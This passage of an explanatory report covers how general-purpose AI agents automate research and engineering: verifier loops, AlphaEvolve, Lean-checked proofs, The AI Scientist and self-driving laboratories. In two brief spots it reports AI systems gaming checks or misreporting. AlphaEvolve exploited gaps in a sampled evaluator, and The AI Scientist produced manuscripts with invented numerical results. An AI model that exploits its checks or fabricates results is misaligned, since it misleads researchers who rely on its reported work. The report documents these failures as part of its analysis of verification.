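# Automating Science and Engineering with General-Purpose AI: How It Works, Why Few People See It, and What It Could Change

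## What does it mean to automate science and engineering with general-purpose AI?

Automating science and engineering with general-purpose AI means using models like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do parts of research and technical design, such as reading the literature, proposing ideas, writing code, running simulations, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Scientists have used computers for some of these tasks since the 1960s, but each program did one job. A single model can now do at least a little of nearly every task.

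### General-purpose models, specialised models and agents

A general-purpose AI system runs on a model trained for many kinds of task. This is usually a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on huge quantities of it, and in the process becomes able to answer questions, translate and write software. *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page on European Union law from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with those trained for "just one special, narrowly defined task".

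AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known specialised scientific model. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a folded protein from its sequence of amino acids. It does this extremely well, but it can't suggest which protein is worth studying or write up the result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that people generally give a predictive model its problem, its training data, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the measure of success.

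An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A language model produces text, and software around the model scans that text for requests in a set format, such as a search query or code to execute. The software carries out the requests and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or hits a limit on time or money. People use the word "agent" loosely, and the European Commission notes in guidance on the EU's AI Act that "AI agent" has no legal definition, though an agent typically contains a general-purpose model.

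Agents built on language models often use specialised models as tools. The language model breaks a goal into steps, writes the input for the specialised model, and chooses the next step based on the structure or property it predicts. ChemCrow, a 2024 system on King's list of examples, connected a language model to specialist chemistry tools along these lines. Biologists already use both kinds of model. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model, nearly the share that acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Authors don't always mention their tools, so actual use may well be higher.

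### One project in six phases

Research is a series of quite different jobs, and AI is better at some than at others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work of a company that develops AI models into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and splits these into more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by the tasks they involve. Its AI counterpart is a first attempt, according to its authors, Denain, Kwon and Ho, and they drew it up for AI research alone, but the six phases fit most technical projects tolerably well.

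Suppose a company wants a better electrolyte for its lithium-ion batteries. The electrolyte is the liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes. It is usually a lithium salt dissolved in a mixture of solvents, with small amounts of additives.

The project starts with the *decide* phase. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to the company's own researchers, this phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. The battery company has to choose between faster charging, longer life and lower fire risk, since improving one often worsens another. This work is thinking, and a language model can collect past results and lay out the options, but the choice depends on what the company wants and how much it is prepared to lose.

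*Design* covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and takes both thinking and a good deal of computing. The team might require that a cell keep 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges and still work at −20 °C, then look for salts, solvents and additives that could meet those requirements. A language model can search papers and patents for candidates, and a specialised model can predict how viscous a mixture will be or how easily a molecule will break down at the electrode.

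The electrolyte project differs from AI research at the *build* step. An AI company builds code and datasets. The battery company needs those too, for its simulations, and an agent can write much of the code. But it also needs physical cells filled with the electrolytes, so a person or a robot has to weigh the salt, keep moisture out, and fill and seal each cell.

In an AI company, *run* means training and testing models and keeping the computers working. For the electrolyte, it means running computer simulations, then doing the physical work of charging and discharging test cells for weeks or months. Machines can do some of that physical work too. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock in battery chemistry and other fields.

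*Analyse* is mostly computing and thinking. If one cell dies early, the additive may be bad or the seal may have leaked, and finding out which may require someone to open the cell and examine the electrode under a microscope. King lists telling a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities AI systems still need for higher autonomy. *Communicate*, the last phase, is thinking and writing: the report, the patent application, and the instructions for the factory.

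So an AI company can complete all six phases with little more than thought and computers, while the battery company has to work with physical materials in at least two of them and often in a third. Much of the measurement has been of how much AI speeds up AI research, and those results therefore apply only partly to batteries or drugs. Denain, Kwon and Ho also caution that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human research project, which a list of human tasks would miss.

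The electrolyte project is also more engineering than science. A scientist wants to know why a certain additive slows the ageing of a cell. An engineer wants a working design that meets the specification, and may be content if the cell passes and nobody is sure why. This affects how easily people can automate the work, because an AI system needs a *verifier*, something that tells whether a candidate answer is right or good. A specification supplies one: the cell kept 80% of its capacity or it didn't. An explanation has no such finish line. (Specifications leave things out, though. An electrolyte can pass every test on the list and then turn out to corrode the factory's pipes.)

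### Degrees of automation

A system can work across many stages of research and still have very little autonomy in any of them. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey in *The Innovation Reviews*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that links the stages of scientific work with levels of autonomy, from assistants for single tasks to increasingly autonomous "machine scientists". Considering both stage and autonomy, one can describe an agent that writes simulation code unaided but has no control over the budget.

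Four degrees of autonomy are enough for most purposes: answering questions, doing delegated tasks, running a whole loop under supervision, and choosing the questions. Two other works from 2026 define numbered levels that roughly match these. King uses levels 0 to 5, and *AutoResearch AI*, a survey of research automation from May, uses L0 to L4, where L0 is research by people alone.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people do | King | AutoResearch AI |
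|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Finds and summarises papers, explains, suggests, drafts | Carry out the research and judge each answer | 0–1 | L1 |
| Doing delegated tasks | Writes and runs code, performs analyses, joins several steps together | Set the task, check the result, decide whether to go on | 1–2 | L2 |
| Running a whole loop under supervision | Selects experiments, executes them, analyses the results, selects the next ones | Set the goal and the limits, step in when something goes wrong | 3 | L3 |
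| Choosing the questions | Finds problems worth solving and pursues them | Set broad aims and ethical limits, or only audit afterwards | 4–5 | L4 |

Much everyday use is at the lowest degree. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. All three have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People also tend to use a chat product more for questions than for long assignments.

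Delegation has advanced quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AutoResearch AI* places even The AI Scientist at this level of delegation. That 2024 system goes from an idea through code and experiments to a finished manuscript on machine learning, but a human researcher still has to judge whether the result is valid and new. Automating more steps doesn't by itself raise a system's level on this scale.

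The two scales rate supervised loops differently. King's level 3 requires a system to select and execute experiments, analyse them and update its model, all within a question and a range of experiments that people set beforehand. Self-driving laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments that software selects, already do this. *AutoResearch AI* has a stricter L3, which requires credible progress across many stages of research without people inspecting every important step. The paper found no mature example and placed current systems mostly at L1 and L2. A robot that searched mixtures of six solvents for months without human intervention could meet King's level 3, but it would fall short of *AutoResearch AI*'s L3 if a chemist still had to judge whether the winning mixture was any good.

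King distinguishes a system that finds subsidiary questions within a field people have chosen (level 4) from one that identifies important problems for itself (level 5). In August 2026, King wrote that no existing system matched a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy. Guo and colleagues expect that people will still frame the problems, exercise critical judgement and be accountable, while AI does the large-scale exploration and execution. Other researchers aim higher, and King describes a challenge to build systems capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and considers progress ahead of schedule.

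None of these levels measures quality. King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A single grade can also hide differences between tasks, which is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's approach of rating each task separately, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the authors' own judgement, as they acknowledge.

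### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

Attempts to automate science go back to at least 1965, when Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan started DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, which records the masses of a molecule's fragments. DENDRAL relied on rules of thumb from chemists, and its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules from data. According to Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026) to an issue of the journal *Dædalus*, such systems were stuck by the late 1980s because extracting rules from experts was slow and expensive. King and colleagues then connected reasoning software to robots. Their machine Adam, which they described in 2004 and 2009, worked with rival hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, an interested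 party, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor, Eve, which still runs in a newer form, searched for compounds that could work as drugs. That task is closer to engineering, while Adam's search for explanations is closer to science.

AlphaFold 2 followed in 2021. It learned from data instead of rules written by experts, and its developers released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Language-model agents arrived soon after. Coscientist (2023) combined a language model with web search, code execution and laboratory equipment to design and perform chemistry, and Robin (2026) used agents for literature search and data analysis to propose and update hypotheses in biology. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology.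 MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition placed the announcement within a wider disagreement. AI companies present their systems as independent discoverers, while some observers think this misdescribes science, where new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. Asking who chose the question and who checked the answer would probably resolve more of this disagreement than debating the word "discovery".

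### Two claims about this use of AI

Nolan, introducing a 2023 book on AI in science from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), wrote that faster research "could be the most economically and socially valuable of all AI's uses". The argument is that research feeds into many industries and treatments, and that growth from better research should last longer than growth from automating the production of goods. But Nolan also observed that AI had contributed little to research and treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that some celebrated achievements may matter less than people think. The book predates nearly all of the agents above, so Nolan's assessment doesn't take them into account.

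The other claim is that hardly anyone outside the field sees it happening. Manyika, a senior executive at Google, compares science now to the time just before ChatGPT came out in 2022, because people at the frontier recognise what AI is doing for science and the general public is much less aware of it. Part of Manyika's explanation is that the effects reach people indirectly, whereas anyone can try a chatbot. This is an insider's impression more than a measurement, but the electrolyte shows how it could be true. Someone who buys a car with the new battery may notice that it charges faster, but they couldn't tell from the car whether a chemist or an AI agent picked the additive.

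## How do AI agents do research and engineering that a computer can check?

A programmer can find out in seconds whether new code for multiplying two matrices is correct and faster by running it, comparing its answers with the old code's, and timing it, while a battery company has to wait weeks to learn whether an electrolyte works. When a computer can check the results, an AI agent can succeed even if nearly all its attempts fail. Most of the striking results of 2025 and 2026 come from work that a computer can check.

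### Propose, test, score, revise

AI agents do this work in a loop. A language model generates a candidate, such as a program, a proof or a design, and a verifier tests it and returns a score or an error message. The model uses that result to revise the candidate or generate a different one. The loop stops when a candidate passes or the money runs out.

Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, independent of the others. Each fails with probability 0.999, so the chance that 3,000 candidates all fail is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and the chance of at least one success is about 95%. With 300 candidates, that chance is only about 26%, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600.

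This only works if tests are quick. One computer can test 3,000 candidates in 50 minutes if each test takes a second, but a test rig that needs six weeks per test would take almost 350 years.

The verifier also has to be reliable. On average, three of the 3,000 candidates are good. If the verifier passes all three but also wrongly passes one bad candidate in 100, about 30 bad ones get through, and a candidate picked at random from those that pass will be bad about ten times out of eleven. Generating more candidates doesn't improve these odds, because the false passes grow as fast as the real ones. If the verifier wrongly passes only one bad candidate in 100,000, nearly every candidate that passes is good. Revision can make an unreliable verifier's results worse than these numbers suggest, because each round pushes the candidates towards whatever scores well, including by exploiting the verifier's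 mistakes.

Assuming that the attempts are independent is also optimistic. If a model lacks the idea that a problem needs, its 3,000th try may be as unlikely to succeed as its first. But a loop that builds on its best earlier attempts can do much better than repeated independent attempts. The 95% figure therefore shows why making many attempts helps, but it isn't a reliable forecast for a particular problem.

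### AlphaEvolve: searching for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary coding agent. It keeps a population of programs and improves them by a process like natural selection. Even when the goal is a mathematical object, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that produces it. For example, a mathematician who wants to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius asks for a program that prints the circles' positions and sizes. A program scores higher if its circles have a larger total radius.

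*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes two main parts, a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that takes some of the better programs found so far and changes them. The evaluator, which the user typically writes, runs each new program and gives it a score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) goes through the cycle for an engineering job, speeding up code that calculates with encrypted data on Google's own AI chips:

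1. A programmer writes task-specific instructions, an example program to start from, and an evaluator.
2. The system draws programs from its database, combines them with prompts, and passes the result to language models.
3. The models write changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the new code, and the evaluator scores and ranks it.
5. Only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

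If the system kept only the best program, the search would soon get stuck on small variations of it. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves some variety. It uses an "island" model, in which several populations evolve separately, and MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by properties such as length and complexity and keeps the best one in each cell. A long, unusual program with a mediocre score can then survive long enough to become the ancestor of a good one.

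People supply a description of the problem, a naive first program and the evaluator. Preparing these often takes longer than expected. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered unwritten constraints only when the system violated them. The work of specifying the problem therefore offsets some of the work that AlphaEvolve saves in searching for a solution.

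The engineering uses are closest to ordinary products. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data-centre scheduling, hardware circuits and the low-level code for matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind reported its own measurements in the 2025 paper that introduced the system, AlphaEvolve. The scheduling task was to assign work to machines without leaving one with spare memory but no spare processor time, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scoring rule, which engineers tested in a simulator on past workloads. In live use, the rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve's new matrix multiplication code ran 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, though standard design software independently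 found the same saving at a later stage.

The company reported these figures about its own product. The percentages are small, but 0.7% of Google's computers is still a large number of machines. The scheduling case also had an unusually good check, because engineers could compare the simulator's prediction with what happened in the data centres.

Outsiders can now build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published scores, so it doesn't show which system does better on the same computing budget. When run on equal budgets, CodeEvolve outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

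A numerical evaluator can accept wrong answers in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a mathematician needs a function that is positive everywhere. No program can test every point individually, so the evaluator tests 1,000 of them. A search that rewards high scores may well find a function that is positive at all 1,000 points but negative somewhere in between. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited gaps of this sort. A stricter evaluator can close them, but it may be slower, in which case the search can test fewer candidates on the same budget.

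### Lean: a verifier for proofs

Mathematical proof has a much stronger verifier in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. A shared library called Mathlib supplies standard definitions and thousands of known theorems that new proofs can build on.

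A developer can put Lean inside the search loop. The language model writes part of a proof, Lean returns an error at the line that fails, and the model rewrites it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus produced full Lean proofs settling nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model can also find an argument in ordinary mathematical prose first and then translate it into Lean, as OpenAI did with ten results from August 2026. People wrote the manuscripts together with the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised them, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for a model), according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

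Without Lean, checking proofs takes a lot of expert work. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade answers to a set of ten problems in the same project. That is three experts per problem, so nobody could repeat this grading thousands of times. Between them, the four AI systems tested gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems.

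People still have to get the formal statement right. Lean can check that a proof proves the theorem in the file, but that theorem may not be the one mathematicians care about. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a claim that involves subtraction may be much easier to prove than intended. Someone has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof, though how much less depends on the subject.

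### Mathematics in October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems. Most results each came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive chat service.

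*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of those three hours at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts, including the failures, used as much computing as a successful one, the cost per published result would be about eleven times higher, which is still low next to a mathematician's salary. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of what it tried.

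Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Readers had only the text for the rest, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues reasonably consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics, but errors matter more when papers depend on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them at the time.

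Nor had anyone yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In some cases this was a small worry. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. (The full Riemann hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved it in November.)

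The release also meant that people could know a theorem was true without understanding why. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote a day later in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, also a theoretical computer scientist, had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than known methods do. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz found that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that its construction was one of "alien craziness".

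When a result has no certificate, experts have to work through it themselves, as happened with integer multiplication. One paper in the release proposes an algorithm that multiplies n-digit binary numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had thought impossible. David Harvey, co-inventor of the previous best algorithm, is one of the few people equipped to judge it. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey had understood only a small part, mostly by questioning Anthropic's Claude Fable about the paper. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), dated 20 October, Harvey called the result plausible and knew of no Lean proof. Harvey wrote that a Lean proof would greatly increase confidence, provided that a Lean expert had also checked the definitions and the main statement.

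#### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

A month later, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had both kinds of check for a single theorem. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had asked whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. They made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would rule this out.

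If a quantum computer takes T looks at the string, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

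Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes it by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes it by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so x₁ has an influence of half of 0.04, or 0.02, as does x₂. The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where d is the polynomial's degree and v is its variance, no matter how many bits there are.

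An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, fills in the value, finds the most influential bit of the polynomial that remains, and continues until the polynomial is nearly constant. That constant is roughly the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. The number of bits the ordinary computer reads grows as a power of T, so the quantum computer's advantage on most random strings can't be exponential.

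PSI ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model, and the system completed a proof on the third day. It then improved the result twice. Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version. Four theorists, who had proved a special case in August, read the proof and began writing a shorter exposition for experts. People had supplied the conjecture, the research system and earlier mathematics that the proof builds on. It is unclear how much PSI's system added to what the Anthropic model could do alone, and Aaronson doesn't know either.

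In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing the proof before personally understanding it. Lean had certified it, and experts had gone through it. That is a good standard, since an earlier attempt at the conjecture, which Aaronson had written about in 2019, turned out to contain an error. But a Lean certificate doesn't stop people from misinterpreting a theorem. One computer scientist told a large audience on X that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. It rules out only one kind of speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist, and it doesn't affect Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers.

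#### The Fourier transform and matrix multiplication

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners, audio formats and mobile phones all use it. The obvious method takes about N² operations for N samples. In 1965 Cooley and Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N, and for decades nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary. OpenAI's October release improved slightly on N log N. On 24 November the company published a proof that, in the standard theoretical model, about N√(log N) operations are enough, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and that no method can use fewer.

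In this model, each operation forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available, and an algorithm is measured by how many operations it uses. According to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the Lean proof covers both the upper and the lower bound, but not a corollary about multiplying polynomials. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on a desktop Apple chip, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps and no added axioms, which could have let the proof assume its conclusion. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the checker rejected the proof, as it should. Ikesan used Lean's standard kernel, so repeating the check with a second, independently written kernel would give stronger evidence that the proof is correct.

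The practical gain is small. With a million samples, the logarithm is roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, which limits the saving to a factor of four or five however good the code. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which makes up most of the real running time. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep the old algorithm.

On the same day, OpenAI also published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the way schools teach takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that a smaller exponent is possible, and many theorists came to believe the true value was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that a proof could rule out 2 at all, because he had expected that to be nearly as hard as the P versus NP problem. A search that tries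 out algorithms, as AlphaEvolve does, can lower the upper bound by finding faster ones, but showing that no faster algorithm exists requires a proof. Lean can check such a proof as readily as it checks an algorithm's correctness.

### The AI Scientist: a whole study and a paper

A computer can check only part of a machine-learning study, whereas a proof assistant's kernel can accept or reject an entire formal proof. It can check whether the code ran and what accuracy a model reached, but someone must judge whether the idea was worth testing, the comparison was fair and the conclusion was justified. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and university researchers, automates the entire study, including these judgements.

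*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes a system that works in four phases. In the first, a language model is given a subfield and builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. It searches the literature and drops ideas that look too similar to existing papers. In the second, the system runs experiments, either by modifying a template, which is working code that people provide for a known method, or by writing its own code. When it writes its own, it explores many versions in a branching search with four stages: a first working version, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. In the third phase, the system fills in a blank conference template section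 by section, with up to 20 rounds of searching for citations. In the fourth, an Automated Reviewer grades the paper.

The team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The paper reported a negative result, which fit the workshop's topic of disappointing results in deep learning.

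People supplied the workshop's theme and the system itself, and they also did some of the verifying. At each stage they picked the most promising outputs, checking whether the idea fitted the theme, whether the code implemented it correctly, and whether the formatting was right. They didn't edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others and at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would then have had to find the three among the others, which is the hard part when candidates are easy to generate. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

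One way to automate the picking would be to use the Automated Reviewer, which combines five machine-written reviews into one decision. Yamada and colleagues report that it agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. On papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers in a 2021 experiment. But it wrongly accepted 52% of the papers that should have failed, compared with 17% for human reviewers.

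This difference matters a great deal for a search loop. Suppose one generated paper in ten deserves acceptance. Out of 100 papers, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 8 of the 10 good ones and 47 of the 90 bad ones, so only 15% of the papers it passed would be good. The difference also makes one of the paper's more hopeful findings harder to interpret. The quality of generated papers rose with newer models and more computing per paper, but quality was measured by the Automated Reviewer. The trend could reflect better papers or papers that only look more acceptable.

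Independent testers were less impressed by the first version, from 2024, which Sakana said produced papers for about $15 each. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that some manuscripts contained invented numerical results. Its developers acknowledge that the newer version still makes mistakes of this type, including wrong implementations, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares Sakana's two versions with systems that use other designs, such as CycleResearcher, which works in repeated cycles, and FARS, which divides the work among several agents. Both build review into the process, which helps to the extent that the built-in reviewer can recognise a bad paper, so the problem of the 52% applies here too.

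### Counting discoveries

A verifier can confirm that an answer is correct without showing whether it is new. The first AI Scientist was supposed to filter out old ideas, but the independent test found that it had labelled a standard way of training neural networks in small batches as novel.

Mathematicians have had the same trouble with a website on which Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Erdős. The site lists a problem as "open" if Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), some had been solved years earlier and were relabeled when someone found or verified the old solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, but it had found solutions already in print. Finding them was useful because the papers were obscure,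 but Lean would have accepted the proofs whether or not they were new.

Famous problems are less vulnerable to this error, because many specialists would know if a solution existed. Hardly anyone could have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) lists the hypothesis among dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved in the few months before December. Counterexamples, which are often easy to check and suit a brute-force search, were a minority of the results in OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues counted 78 among the 372, or 21%.

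The value of these solutions is harder to judge. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written in August before the largest releases, concluded that mathematics was probably speeding up but found the value of the extra work difficult to quantify. It called the rate of solving problems on existing lists a crude metric. The October releases make the acceleration much harder to doubt, but they don't settle how valuable the work is. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them.

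## What changes when the test is a physical experiment?

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, or of testing a program by running it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes each test as "slow, costly, and partially informative". Yeast has to grow for most of a day before anyone can tell whether a chemical harms it, and every attempt uses up cells and chemicals. The resulting measurement is noisy, and the experiment usually tests only a stand-in for what researchers want to know. For example, a drug that works on cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient.

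An agent can't practically fail thousands of times for each success when a chemist has to run its experiments by hand. Self-driving laboratories are designed to make experiments cheaper and to choose them better.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

Suppose the battery company automates its search for an electrolyte. One program picks a batch of mixtures, and another translates them into commands for the machines. Robots measure out the liquids and fill the test cells. Instruments record how the cells perform, and the first program uses the measurements to pick the next batch.

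The picking has often been a job for statistics. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists laboratories that used Bayesian optimisation, or close relatives of it, to make nanocrystals and to look for new inorganic materials. This method fits a model to the results so far. For each untested mixture, the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty, and one common rule is to test the mixture with the highest score:

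score = prediction + k × uncertainty

The value of k sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts that mixture A will keep 82% of its capacity, give or take 1 point, and that mixture B will keep 79%, give or take 5. With k = 1, A scores 83 and B scores 84, so the laboratory tests B. B will probably be worse than A, but it has a better chance of being excellent.

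A language model can also choose the next experiment. It handles uncertainty less rigorously than Bayesian optimisation, but it can read papers and suggest an ingredient outside the initial list of options, which Bayesian optimisation can't do. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited impact of early self-driving laboratories to narrow scope, equipment that worked together poorly, and reliance on human-written rules. General-purpose models could plausibly help with the scope and the rules, but they can't make machines from different manufacturers physically compatible.

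A robot also can't follow a plan written in ordinary prose. It needs instructions that specify which liquid goes into which well and in what volume. So the language model fills in a structured file, and a checking program rejects the file if, for example, the volumes add up to more than a well can hold. This check is as quick as any in the previous section, but it only shows that the robot can carry out the experiment, not that the experiment is worth doing.

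People do the rest of the work. They prepare and load the chemicals, review plans for safety, and decide whether a strange result is a discovery or the effect of a fault such as a blocked pipette. They also fix problems that interrupt the experiments. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests inorganic materials, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work at night. A graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to solve the problem remotely, as Sisson reports. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

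### Ginkgo and GPT-5: 36,000 mixtures

The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to its automated laboratory in Boston and gave it a recipe to improve for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The goal was to minimise the cost per gram of one protein. The protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield from the brightness of each well.

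In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each plate with 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. Robots filled the plates and usually left them for about 20 hours. GPT-5 then received the yields and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, or roughly 200 mixtures a day, which would be impossible by hand. But GPT-5 had only six rounds to learn from its mistakes, while a program search can go through thousands.

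The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and its yield was 27% higher. It's harder to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved, because people kept improving the process while it worked. The paper's round-by-round account covers 480 of the plates:

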